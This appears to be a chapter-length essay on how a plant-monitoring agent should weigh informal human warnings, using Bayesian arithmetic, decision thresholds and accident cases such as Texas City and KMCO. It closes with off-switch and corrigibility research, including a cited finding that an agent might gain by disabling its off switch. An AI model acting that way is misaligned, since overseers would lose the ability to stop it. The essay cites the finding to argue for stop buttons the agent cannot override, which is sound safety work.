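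An accident at BP's refinery in Texas City shows that a reassuring reading can be badly wrong. On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a 170-foot tower that separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) found that the tower's level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. At 1:04 p.m. it showed a level of 7.9 feet and falling, while the true level was 158 feet. Ten minutes later the tower overflowed. The explosions and fire that followed killed 15 people and injured 180.

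The transmitter's calibration assumed the wrong density for the liquid. Worn parts had jammed the backup high-level alarm, and the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years. The jammed alarm would have been silent at any level, but the control room operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. When the tower was nearly full, the transmitter was still giving readings much like those of an ordinary start-up, so its readings and the alarm's silence both had likelihood ratios close to 1.

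An agent with the same instruments could have found the problem by comparing them. The backup alarm should have sounded when the transmitter read about 78%, but it hadn't sounded when the day shift resumed filling with the transmitter at 97%, so at least one of them was wrong. The operators didn't know the alarm's set point, but an agent could look it up. An agent could also compare the flows into and out of the tower, which the control system displayed on different screens. Shortly after 10 a.m., 20,000 barrels a day were going in and the display showed 4,100 coming out. The outflow reading was wrong too, but even with that reading, the tower would have been gaining about 660 barrels an hour while its level appeared to fall.

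None of the operators knew that the tower was overfilling, so nobody gave a warning that the readings could have outweighed. The lack of warnings was misleading too. The operators outside didn't hear the relief valves open, probably because escaping liquid is much quieter than the vapour they were used to.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also found that an earlier safety review had relied on the transmitter and its alarm to conclude that the tower could not credibly overfill. The faulty instrument would mislead an agent that took its base rate from such a review twice, first by making the base rate too low and then by giving a reassuring reading.

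### When several people report the same thing

Suppose each worker on a site mentions an odd smell 50% of the time when there is a leak and 10% of the time when there isn't, a likelihood ratio of 5. The base rate of leaks is 1%, and the agent hears three workers report a smell. If they noticed it separately, the ratios multiply to 125 and the chance of a leak is 56%. If one worker smelled something and the other two are repeating his remark, the ratio stays at about 5 and the chance of a leak is about 5%.

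The rule that covers both cases gives the second report its own ratio, calculated on the assumption that the first report has already happened:

$$\frac{P(R_1, R_2 \mid F)}{P(R_1, R_2 \mid \text{not } F)} = \frac{P(R_1 \mid F)}{P(R_1 \mid \text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(R_2 \mid R_1, F)}{P(R_2 \mid R_1, \text{not } F)}$$

Even occasional repetition makes a second report much weaker evidence. Suppose the second worker repeats the first one's remark 20% of the time, whatever he smells, and otherwise reports what he smells himself. He then reports a smell 60% of the time when there is a leak (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) and 28% of the time when there isn't (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), so his ratio drops from 5 to 2.1. If he repeats the remark 60% of the time, the ratio drops to 1.25, and his report adds little evidence.

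Workers who have never spoken to each other can still all be misled by the same drain. Suppose a gas leak produces a noticeable smell 90% of the time, and something harmless, such as a drain, produces a similar smell on 9% of the days without a leak. Anyone nearby reports a smell 60% of the time if there is one and 1% of the time if there isn't. One report is then nearly 9 times as likely with a leak as without. An agent that multiplied the ratios for three such reports would get about 630, but the correct figure is 10. Two reports leave practically no doubt that there is a smell, but the smell itself is only ten times as likely with a leak as without, so even a hundred more reports from the same room wouldn't raise the ratio above 10. To do that, the agent needs evidence that distinguishes gas from drains, such as a reading from a portable detector or a report from somewhere the drain's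 smell couldn't reach.

The agent should also count the people who say nothing. The workers in the earlier example report a smell on 50% of occasions with a leak and 10% without. If 20 of them are in the room, the agent should expect ten reports with a leak and two without. If three speak up, the likelihood ratio is 125 × (0.5/0.9)<sup>17</sup>, or about 0.006, so the three reports and 17 silences together are strong evidence against a leak.

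Few real sites are so simple, as Palmer showed. An agent should count a person's silence as evidence only if that person was breathing the same air and would have told it about a smell. It can often find this out by asking.

### Learning how far to trust each person

An operator who makes five reports a year gives an agent little to judge her by. The usual statistical remedy is to start from what is known about people in her role and let her own record gradually take over. The agent treats the share of her reports that prove right as an unknown number between 0 and 1, and describes its uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. They work like imaginary past reports, *a* of them right and *b* of them wrong. After *n* real reports, of which *r* were right, the estimate is

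$$\frac{a + r}{a + b + n}$$

In the pump example, about one report in six was right, so the agent could start every operator at *a* = 4 and *b* = 20.

| Reports that proved right | Share from her record alone | Estimate starting from her role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 14% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 21% |
| 10 of 25 | 40% | 29% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 35% |

The first row matters most. An operator who is right one time in six has a 40% chance of being wrong five times in a row. An agent that relied on individual records would disregard four in ten ordinary operators after their first year, and might never collect the evidence that would change its estimate.

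The larger the total of *a* and *b*, the more slowly the estimate moves, so the total should reflect how much people in the role really differ. Starting at 4 and 20 assumes that operators' true percentages have a standard deviation of about 7 points. If a site's records show a wider spread, the agent should use smaller numbers in the same proportion. On a ward, it could start from the Mayo Clinic's confirmation rates, 68% for nurses in their first year and 79% for the others. If the starting rate counts as ten imaginary cases, the estimate for a newcomer whose first two worries came to nothing would drop from 68% to 57%.

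The share of reports that prove right also depends on the base rate of faults, so the same operator will seem more reliable if her pump is worn out. Her hit rate and false alarm rate depend less on the pump's condition, but the agent can estimate her false alarm rate much sooner. In five years at 200 shifts a year, she would work about 995 shifts with a sound pump and raise about 20 false alarms, enough to put her false alarm rate between roughly 1% and 3%. She would meet only about five faults, and if she reported four of them, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 96%. The agent can therefore learn her false alarm rate from her own record, but it should estimate her hit rate mostly from other operators' records.

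### Turning words into probabilities

Nurses at the Mayo Clinic gave the researchers a number, whereas an operator is more likely to say that there is a hiss near the tank. Robotics researchers have worked out how to use such phrases in calculations. Burks, Loefgren and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search*, use a softmax function, which gives the probability that a person would choose phrase *i* from a list of *m* phrases to describe something at position *s*:

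$$P(D = i \mid s) = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot s + b_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{w_j \cdot s + b_j}}$$

The function scores every phrase for that position, then divides each score by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The weights *w* and *b* come from calibration data, in which people describe things whose positions the researchers know.

For a choice between "near the tank" and "not near the tank", with only the distance *d* in metres to consider, the fitted function might be

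$$P(\text{near} \mid d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(d - 10)/2}}$$

People would then use "near" 95% of the time at 4 metres, 27% of the time at 12 metres and almost never at 30. Suppose one of three valves at those distances from the tank is leaking, and the agent has no reason to suspect one more than another. The agent can apply Bayes' rule to the operator's report without choosing a cutoff distance for "near". If she says the hiss is near the tank, the probability of a leak is 78% for the closest valve, 22% for the middle one and almost zero for the farthest. If she says it isn't near the tank, the probabilities are 3%, 41% and 56%.

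The robot that Burks and colleagues built also chose its own questions as it chased a moving target through several rooms. At each step, it asked a person watching security cameras the questions whose answers would help the search most, such as whether the target was in front of a particular object.

People can also be mistaken, or be talking about something other than what the agent has in mind. Wakayama and Ahmed (2021) therefore treat the subject of a report as another unknown in *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing*. Suppose a site has two leaks, A and B, whose positions the agent knows only roughly, and a worker says he can smell gas near the tank. He could mean A or B, or he could be wrong.

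The agent weights each possibility by multiplying its probability before the report by the probability that the worker would then have used this phrase. Suppose 20% of reports are mistaken and the rest are split evenly between leaks A and B. If a mistaken worker picks at random from five phrases, he says "near the tank" a fifth of the time, so the weight is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Given where the agent thinks the leaks are, a worker who meant A would use the phrase 50% of the time and one who meant B would use it 10% of the time, so their weights are 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Dividing each weight by the total gives a 71% chance that he means A, 14% that he means B and 14% that he is mistaken. The agent then moves its estimate of A's position strongly towards the tank and its estimate of B's position slightly, but keeps part of each old estimate in case the report was wrong.

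Wakayama and Ahmed tested this in simulations of a Mars rover looking for four rock specimens. A simulated astronaut described what the cameras showed, with a false report rate of 10% for the rover's camera and 20% for a drone's.

| How the rover used the reports | Missions completed, out of 20 | Specimens found on average, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them | 0 | 2.4 |
| Believed all of them | 0 | 1.4 |
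| Gave fixed weights to the possible meanings | 14 | 3.4 |
| Kept only the likeliest meaning | 5 | 2.15 |
| Weighed every meaning, including a mistake | 19 | 3.95 |

The rover did worse when it believed every report than when it ignored them all, even though most of the reports were true. A single false report could wipe out the probability at a specimen's true location, leaving the rover no reason to look there. Keeping only the most likely meaning of a report failed in much the same way. An agent at a plant would make this mistake if it decided on cavitation after one conversation and dropped the bearing from its calculations.

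The method judges a report partly by how well it fits what the rover already believes, which is a weakness when the report is a warning. In one of the paper's examples, it gave a correct report a higher probability of being mistaken than a false one, because the false one pointed to a place where the rover already expected to find something. The most valuable warnings on a plant contradict what the agent believes, and the method would rate them as more likely to be mistaken. It also treats successive reports as independent, so it would count a repeated rumour several times.

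The rover did better when it overestimated the astronaut's error rate than when it underestimated that rate. This result doesn't justify extra scepticism on a plant, because people could die if an agent doubts a true report of gas, whereas a search robot that doubts a true report loses time.

The meaning of a phrase also depends on the surroundings. For example, what counts as "in front of" a building depends on where its doors are. Sitdhipol, Sukprasongdee and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations*, trained a neural network to work this out from a map. They showed 56 online workers places on maps of Bangkok and Washington, DC, and asked whether phrases such as "next to" described them. They kept the workers' disagreements so that the network would learn how often people use a phrase, not just what the majority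 would call correct.

On new maps, the network predicted people's answers as well as rules written by experts. Its average error was 0.384, against 0.387 for the rules and 1.015 for random guesses. Error here is the negative log-likelihood, which falls as a model gives more probability to the answers people chose. The network's errors also varied less. It had learned, for instance, that people treat a small building with a recess as a solid block when they judge what is near it. The experts' rules did not include this.

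Sitdhipol and colleagues simulated 150 searches for a suspicious bag. The robot took 1,054 steps on average when it combined its own camera with a person's typed descriptions, compared with 2,021 using only the camera and 1,804 using only the descriptions. But the person saw the bag's exact position on a map whenever a security camera showed it. The experiment therefore tested how well the robot used vague descriptions from someone who knew where the bag was, which is easier than weighing a hunch.

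A site could use the same approach for sounds by replacing positions with faults. If operators used the word "gravelly" for 40% of pumps that turned out to be cavitating, 5% of those with a bad bearing and 1% of healthy ones, the word would favour cavitation over a healthy pump by 40 to 1 and over a bad bearing by 8 to 1. The calibration data would come from the fitters' findings.

### Formulas and expert judgement

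Research on prediction provides a good argument for giving people's judgement very little weight. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology, and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in 6% to 16%. Experience didn't close the gap, and the experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

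Formulas have this advantage because they apply the same weights every time, whereas people are inconsistent and overrate whatever is vivid. If an operator and an agent are looking at the same trend lines, and the agent has a tested formula for them, the agent should give little weight to the operator's opinion of those lines.

Meehl himself described the exception, in which a formula might predict with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the prediction, because broken legs are too rare to have appeared in the formula's data. The contractor's hose in the cooling basin is a similar fact. No record of past pump faults would include a variable for hoses, but the agent can work out what a falling water level would do.

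Paul Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust pointed out in 1989 that clinicians who are allowed to overrule a formula usually do worse than if they had always followed it, because most of the exceptions they see aren't real. An agent can ask for the fact behind an objection and check whether its data already include it. It should change its estimate if someone says "There's a hose in the basin," but if they say only "This pump is different," it should first ask how.

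An experiment that Hillel Einhorn published in 1972 suggests how to divide the work. Three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. They rated nine features of each slide and judged the overall severity. Their overall judgements did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of the features did so with some success. By analogy, an agent should rely on the operator to notice details such as the gravelly noise and the hose, and on a calculation to combine them.

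If the agent uses a language model to read the report and the readings and produce a probability in one step, it is working more like Meehl's clinicians than like his formulas, and the operator's confident tone may influence the result. It would do better to use the language model to extract the cues, and then do the multiplication explicitly, with ratios that somebody can inspect.

Most of the studies that Meehl and Grove reviewed compared the accuracy of the person and the formula. For an agent that can use both, it matters more whether the person adds anything to the formula. Rohan Alur and colleagues published a test for this in 2023. They pair patients with matching records, swap the doctors' decisions within some of the pairs, and check whether the decisions then fit the outcomes less well. If doctors were using only what is in the record, swapping would make no difference on average.

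The researchers applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors were using information that the standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than they were. So a person can be less accurate than a formula overall and still improve its predictions. In a 2024 study of X-rays, Alur and colleagues found that radiologists' judgement could improve an algorithm's predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and that those patients could be identified in advance. In the Dutch study of nurses' worry, what nurses noticed also made the early warning score more accurate.

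A plant could run a simple version of this test on its own records. It would look for pairs of shifts with matching readings, where only one shift had a fault and the operator reported a problem on only one. If her reports add nothing to the readings, they should fall on the faulty shift about half the time. In a set of 20 pairs, the report would fall on the faulty shift in 15 or more by luck only 2% of the time. At the fault rate in the pump example, one operator would need about 25 years to produce 20 pairs, but 25 operators could produce them in a year.

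## Deciding what to do before the cause is known

Weighing a warning gives an agent a probability, such as the 17% chance that the pump has a fault. Whether the agent should act then depends on what harm or disruption the action would cause and what it could prevent.

Call the probability of the problem *p*. If the problem exists and the agent does nothing, the expected harm is *H*. A protective action reduces that harm to *h*, but costs *C* whether or not there was a problem. Doing nothing therefore costs *pH* on average, and acting costs *C* + *ph*. Acting is cheaper when

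$$p(H - h) > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{H - h}$$

The difference *H* − *h* is the loss averted by acting. It is usually less than the whole harm *H*, because an action may come too late or help only partly. The agent should act when the probability of the problem times the loss averted exceeds the loss that acting would cause. This can be true even when the probability is below one half.

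### A 2.6% risk on a ward

At the Mayo Clinic, an average patient with a worry rating of 3 or 4 had about a 2.6% chance of moving to intensive care within 24 hours. Suppose, using invented figures, that a doctor's visit to the bedside costs $50 and averts a $20,000 loss if the patient is about to become that ill. The visit is then worthwhile at any risk above 0.25% ($50 divided by $20,000), and 2.6% is about ten times that. Moving the patient to intensive care as a precaution might cost $4,000 and avert a $40,000 loss, which raises the threshold to 10%, so a 2.6% risk wouldn't justify the move.

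The study's own count of transfers implied a higher base rate, which would raise the risk to 11%. The visit is worth making at either figure, but the precautionary transfer would be worthwhile only at 11%. An agent therefore needs a more precise probability only when a step is worthwhile at some plausible values and not at others. If the step is worthwhile at all of them, the agent should take it without refining the estimate.

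Doctors also need time for these visits. Nurses rated their worry at 3 or 4 about 490 times during the study, so a fifteen-minute visit each time would have taken about 120 hours across four wards.

### A ladder of responses

An agent usually has options between doing nothing and shutting everything down. It can order them, starting with steps that are cheap and easy to undo. The table lists the steps in this order for the operator's report that a cooling-water pump sounds wrong. All the figures are invented, and each loss averted is the further loss a step prevents once the steps above it are in place.

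| Step | What the agent does | Cost | Further loss averted if there is a fault | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen harder | Sends a fitter with a vibration meter | $60 | $30,000 | 0.2% |
| Clear people | Keeps everyone else out of the pump house | $200 | $20,000 | 1% |
| Hold irreversible steps | Delays taking the spare pump apart for its overhaul | $500 | $25,000 | 2% |
| Slow down | Runs the unit at 80% for an hour | $3,000 | $20,000 | 15% |
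| Shut down | Stops the unit | $120,000 | $150,000 | 80% |

At 17%, the agent should take the first four steps and leave the unit running. Slowing down is barely worth it, since it averts an average loss of about $3,350 and costs $3,000. Clearing people out comes early because keeping a pump house empty costs almost nothing, but it would come much later in a nursing home like the one at Bristol.

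Suppose the fitter gets a vibration reading that is eight times as likely with a fault as without one. The odds of a fault rise from 40:199 to 320:199, a probability of 62%. That is still too low for a shutdown, but the agent can now switch to the spare pump because it had stopped anyone from dismantling that pump. Delaying irreversible steps is valuable mainly because it keeps such options open.

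Switching pumps will solve the problem if the bearing is failing. But if the contractor's hose has lowered the water in the basin, the spare pump will draw from the same low water and may cavitate too. Running the current pump more slowly reduces the strain in both cases. While the cause is unknown, a step that helps with several possible causes can be better than one that works perfectly for the most likely one.

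The $3,000 covers only one hour at the lower rate. If nobody has looked at the pump by then, the agent has to justify a second hour. It should therefore set a time limit on every hold or slowdown and record what would end it.

The agent's owners can also check the policy's yearly cost. A plant with three shifts a day would get about 26 of these reports a year. Taking the first four steps each time would cost about $98,000 and prevent about $416,000 in losses, even though five reports in six are false alarms.

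### Checking first or leaving first

When people smell gas, the order of the steps can matter more than which steps they take. After the explosion at its chocolate factory, Palmer wrote a procedure for odours. According to the NTSB, staff must stop work and determine whether the smell could be dangerous, as the rotten-egg smell of gas would be. If it could be, or if they start to feel unwell, they must leave immediately. The maintenance department now has a portable gas detector, according to the procedure.

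The NTSB objected that this could lead people to investigate a smell when they should leave, and asked Palmer to tell everyone to get out as soon as they smell gas. Palmer replied that making chocolate produces other smells, according to the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, who is quoted in iNFOnews.ca's *Deadly chocolate factory caused by faulty gas fitting, safety board finds*. Homendy answered that people know the difference between gas and chocolate.

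The NTSB's interviews with Palmer's employees suggest that some of them don't recognise a dangerous smell. This is a bigger problem for Palmer's procedure than for the NTSB's, because Palmer relies on staff to identify the smell before they leave. Palmer now trains them with scratch-and-sniff cards, which should help.

The dispute depends partly on how likely a leak is to explode while somebody checks. Call that probability *q*, the damage from an explosion *D*, the cost of an evacuation *C*, and the chance that the smell is a real leak *p*. Leaving immediately costs *C*. Checking first costs *pqD* on average, plus *C* whenever the check finds a leak. Checking first is therefore cheaper only when

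$$(1 - p)\,C > p\,q\,D$$

Suppose an evacuation costs $2,000 in lost work and an explosion with people inside costs $70 million. If the chance of a leak is 20% after one person's report, checking first is cheaper when fewer than one real leak in 8,750 explodes during the check. Most leaks never ignite, so Palmer's procedure might meet this condition when one person reports a faint smell. If three independent reports have raised the chance of a leak to 93%, checking first is cheaper only when fewer than one leak in 465,000 explodes during the check. Nobody could be confident that the risk is that low when the smell has reached several floors of two buildings.

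This calculation makes checking look better than it is, because it assumes that the check uses no resources, is always right and exposes nobody to extra danger. It also treats *p* as known, but a worker who smells gas can't know how many colleagues on other floors have smelled it too.

When someone reports a smell that might be gas, an agent should therefore clear the area first and use the check to decide when people can go back in. If a site had one such report a month and four in five were false, this would cost about $19,000 a year more than checking first. Clearing first would pay for itself if it prevented one explosion like this every 3,600 years. Fixed gas alarms reduce the conflict further because they check continuously while people work. Palmer has installed them in all its buildings. An outside company monitors the alarms and phones the supervisors when one goes off, and the supervisors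 must then evacuate everyone.

### Who goes to look

Someone may still have to find the leak after people have left. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated an accident in which the operators looked for the leak themselves.

The CSB's *Fatal Equipment Rupture, Explosion, and Fire at the KMCO Chemical Facility* (2023) describes an accident at a specialty chemical plant in Crosby, Texas. At 10:41 a.m. on 2 April 2019, a cast-iron filter in a pipe broke and released isobutylene, a highly flammable gas that the plant stored as a liquid. A field operator nearby heard a loud pop and then a whoosh like an air hose coming off. He was a trainee with about six months at the plant and wasn't sure what was escaping, so he called the board operator to come out of the blast-resistant control room and help him assess it.

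The board operator identified the isobutylene and, shortly after 10:45, radioed an order to evacuate the area. Both men went back to the control room. The board operator then put on breathing apparatus and returned to the unit. The leak stopped soon after 10:46, most likely because he closed a valve by hand. He and a second board operator then started water sprays, and a shift supervisor who had left a meeting about 300 feet away came to help. The cloud exploded at 10:51. AIHA's *Employer “Did Not Properly Limit” Emergency Response Role of Operations Staff* reports that the second board operator died, and that the first board operator and the shift supervisor suffered severe burns. The explosion injured at least 28 other workers.

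The operators' actions can be defended. More than 10,000 pounds of isobutylene escaped in about five and a half minutes, and at that rate roughly 9,000 more would have escaped before the explosion if nobody had closed the valve. But the two board operators were still in the cloud almost five minutes after the leak stopped, and breathing apparatus doesn't protect anyone from fire. The CSB criticised KMCO for relying on operators to stop releases quickly before its emergency team assembled, which drew people who were already safe towards the gas.

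KMCO had an automated valve just upstream of the broken filter, but nobody could close it from the control room. An agent connected to that valve could have closed it as soon as the trainee called. It might not have needed the board operator to identify the gas, because a flow meter on the isobutylene system showed a large increase shortly before 10:41. Together with the pop and whoosh the trainee reported, that reading would have pointed to a broken isobutylene pipe. Even an agent that understands the leak has to choose between letting it continue and sending somebody in if it has no valve it can close. Owners should check in advance which valves their agent can operate.

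If someone must go, the agent should choose someone who is trained for the suspected hazard and has the right protection and a detector, and should tell them everything it knows. The person who gave the warning is a poor choice even when the danger is small, because they may have got used to the smell or feel they have to prove they were right. A second look by the same person also adds little independent evidence. In the pump example, a fitter with a vibration meter would learn more than the operator would by listening again.

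### A one-way rule

In many of these cases, an agent may take a precaution because of an informal report, without proof, but may not remove a safeguard on that report alone. For example, it can clear a building because a worker smells gas, but it can't send everyone back in just because a worker says the smell is only the drain.

The rule follows from the thresholds and doesn't require the agent to distrust anybody. Suppose a gas alarm puts the chance of a leak at 50%, and a worker then says the smell is coming from a drain. If she is 20 times as likely to say this when there is no leak, the chance falls to about 5%. That is strong evidence, but people should stay outside if clearing the building is worthwhile whenever the chance of a leak is above 0.1%. Her remark is still useful because it gives whoever has the detector a place to start.

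A second advantage is that someone who deliberately makes a false report can cause a needless stop but can't persuade the agent to remove a protection.

Occasionally the safeguard itself creates the danger. A worker might report that an automatic door has trapped somebody, or that a sprinkler is soaking live electrical equipment. A strict version of the rule would leave the door shut. The agent therefore needs a quick way to reach a person who can authorise it to override the safeguard, and people on site need a way to override it by hand.

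### When stopping is dangerous

The one-way rule also depends on the agent knowing which direction is safe. On 26 April 2018, a refinery owned by Husky Energy in Superior, Wisconsin, exploded while operators were shutting down its fluid catalytic cracker for planned maintenance. This unit uses a powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into lighter products. It handles air and flammable hydrocarbons in connected vessels, and operators have to keep the two from mixing.

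Chemical Processing's *CSB Releases Safety Video on Husky Superior Explosion* describes the failure of a slide valve that should have kept air from mixing with hydrocarbons during the shutdown. FOX 9's *Federal report* says investigators found wear inside the valve that could have let catalyst through even when it was closed. Flying metal punctured a storage tank, and the spilled asphalt caught fire. Safety News Alert reports 36 injured workers and $550 million in damage.

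The accident shows that shutting down has risks of its own. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, concludes that a plant may need different safe operating limits while it is starting up, shutting down or on standby. The shutdown was routine and no warning had prompted it, so the accident isn't evidence that an agent should keep a suspect unit running.

An agent should include these risks in the cost of acting. If a shutdown has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $550 million accident, that adds $55,000 to its cost. In the pump example, the total becomes $175,000, which is more than the $150,000 loss that a shutdown would avert. The agent should then slow the unit or switch pumps instead of shutting down, even if it is certain that the pump has a fault.

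Engineers therefore need to decide in advance which steps make a system safer in each operating state. For a cracker partway through a shutdown, IChemE advises keeping the reactor at a higher pressure than the neighbouring vessels until a solid plate blocks the pipe from the reactor to the next stage. An agent that vented the reactor in response to a worrying noise could remove that pressure difference, which is the only barrier until the plate is in place. If the agent had a list of safe steps for each state, an informal report could trigger any step on the current list but no others. Driverless cars need such lists too, because stopping is safe in a car park but dangerous on a level crossing.

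An agent should consider moving people away in nearly every case where the cause is unknown. FOX 9 reports that many workers had left the Husky unit for a scheduled break before it exploded. The timing was luck, but an agent could deliberately clear the area before it starts a risky change.

### Why an agent gains by letting people stop it

In all these cases, people provide evidence and the agent decides. An agent that defers acts on a person's judgement even when its own estimate favours a different action. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* to work out when deferring makes sense for an agent whose only goal is to serve a person's interests.

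The agent is considering an action whose value to the person, *U*, it doesn't know exactly. It can go ahead, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the agent off. A person who knows *U* and chooses well will allow the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by 0. This can't be worse than the agent's other options:

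$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

Suppose an agent is about to restart a pump. It believes there is a 90% chance that restarting is worth +10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. Restarting without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If an operator would stop every bad restart and allow every good one, waiting for her decision is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average.

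Real operators make mistakes. If she stops 95% of bad restarts but also 20% of good ones, waiting for her is worth 6.95, still well above the 4 from going ahead without her. She could wrongly stop more than half of the good restarts before the agent would do better without her. At that point, only about one in six of her stops would be right, the same proportion as for the pump operator's reports. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 2, and the agent should go ahead without her.

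An overconfident agent would overrule an operator whose judgement was just as good as before. If it put the chance of a bad restart at 0.1% when the true risk was still 10%, it would calculate that restarting immediately was worth 9.94 and waiting for the operator was worth 7.99, so it would not wait.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for the gain from waiting, compared with the agent's next best option, when its beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

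$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

*π*(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, and *π*′ is its slope, which is steep when the person responds strongly to whether the action is good or bad. Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and the person's skill. The second is what the agent would lose if it were switched off at random. An example in the paper is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

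Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found, however, that an agent with too little confidence is ineffective, and that an agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Designers therefore can't make an agent safe just by having it doubt everything. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, an agent will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

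Access to instruments creates another weakness. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that an agent with other sources of information may do better to disable the off switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. Plant agents have thousands of such sources, which is a good reason to build a stop button that works whatever the agent calculates.

### When each side knows something the other does not

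The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. At a plant, they have different information, since the operator has heard the pump and the agent has the readings. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, assuming that the person and the agent share the same goal and reason perfectly. Under those assumptions, if one of them knows everything relevant that the other knows, that one can decide alone. If neither does, always waiting for the person may not be the best policy.

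In their example, an agent is helping someone delete files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the agent knows whether the code it has obtained is for the old system or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
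| Her computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks before running the code, she can't tell whether the code is old or new. Her best response is to refuse if she has the old system and agree if she has the new one, which gives an average of 1. The agent does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She then knows that any code it asks about is new, and the average rises to 1.75.

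But the agent in this example can't explain anything. If it told her which code it had and then waited, she would agree only when the code matched her system, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without losing anything. Partial communication is less reliable, because in some of their games an agent that can send one more message does best by waiting much less often. They leave open how common such games are in practice. An agent that asks an operator whether to continue should therefore share all the relevant readings, after she has finished her own account.

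Sometimes the agent knows about a danger that the person can't see. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. Taking an item from the top shelf is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The floor operator, who can't see the sensor data, puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30%, so she expects the job to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. She would approve it if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead, although it knows the load is likely to fall. If she knew the robot asked only when it had found a hazard, she would treat the question as a warning and stop the job.

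Tong's robot can only proceed or ask, but the one-way rule would also let it pause the job without asking. The example is still a good argument against agents that ask permission for everything, because people will learn to approve their requests without thinking. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats human oversight as a limited resource for the same reason, and studies when to use it.

An agent that obeys every order to stop can still cause an accident if it stops in a dangerous way. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that accepting correction and producing good results are logically independent.

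In the games of Hadfield-Menell and Garber, waiting also does no harm. That is a fair approximation when an agent is deciding whether to restart a pump, but not when a building is filling with gas. An agent should wait for approval before it continues with something doubtful, but it should act to protect people without waiting.

### Stopping work and starting again

Stop-work authority is the right of anyone on site to halt a job they believe is unsafe, without first proving the danger or getting permission. An agent should weigh an informal report such as "That pump sounds wrong" as evidence, but it should treat "Stop" as an instruction. It should immediately carry out whichever stopping procedure its engineers have approved for the current operating state, then ask for the reason. Employers also have to honor this authority in practice, because workers won't use it if they expect a penalty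 for leaving, as workers at Palmer did.

Restarting removes a safeguard, so it needs more evidence than stopping did. A site should name someone in advance, such as a duty engineer, who restarts only after seeing evidence about the problem that prompted the stop. The agent shouldn't make this decision if its instruments didn't support the warning. Its readings were normal before the stop, so normal readings afterwards don't show that anyone has fixed anything. The person who stopped the job shouldn't decide either, because colleagues waiting to get back to work may put pressure on them. Whoever raised the problem should hear what the engineer found and have a chance to object.

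The thresholds also show how much evidence is enough. In the gas example, silent detectors that covered 90% of the possible leak points reduced the chance of a leak from 21% to 2.6%. If people should stay out whenever the chance is above 0.1%, 2.6% is still too high to let them back in. Somebody would also have to search with a portable detector and miss no more than about one in 27 of the leaks that the fixed detectors can't sense.

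Often nobody will find a cause. The engineer can then restart in stages, at a low rate and with few people nearby, and bring everyone else back last. Restarting can be dangerous, as it was at Texas City, so an agent should count that risk against every stop that requires a restart.

### A route past the agent

People also need a way to stop a process when the agent is offline, overloaded or wrong. Martha's Rule gives hospital patients and families a second team to call when the first doesn't respond. A plant could have emergency stop buttons wired directly to the equipment and a phone number for a person who can overrule the agent. The buttons should start a shutdown procedure that engineers have approved, because simply cutting the power could be as dangerous as the original fault.

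Workers have to know when to bypass the agent. The agent could acknowledge every warning within 30 seconds and say what it is doing, and the site could train workers to bypass it if they hear nothing in that time. For gas or fire, they should leave without waiting for a reply and pull the alarm on the way out.

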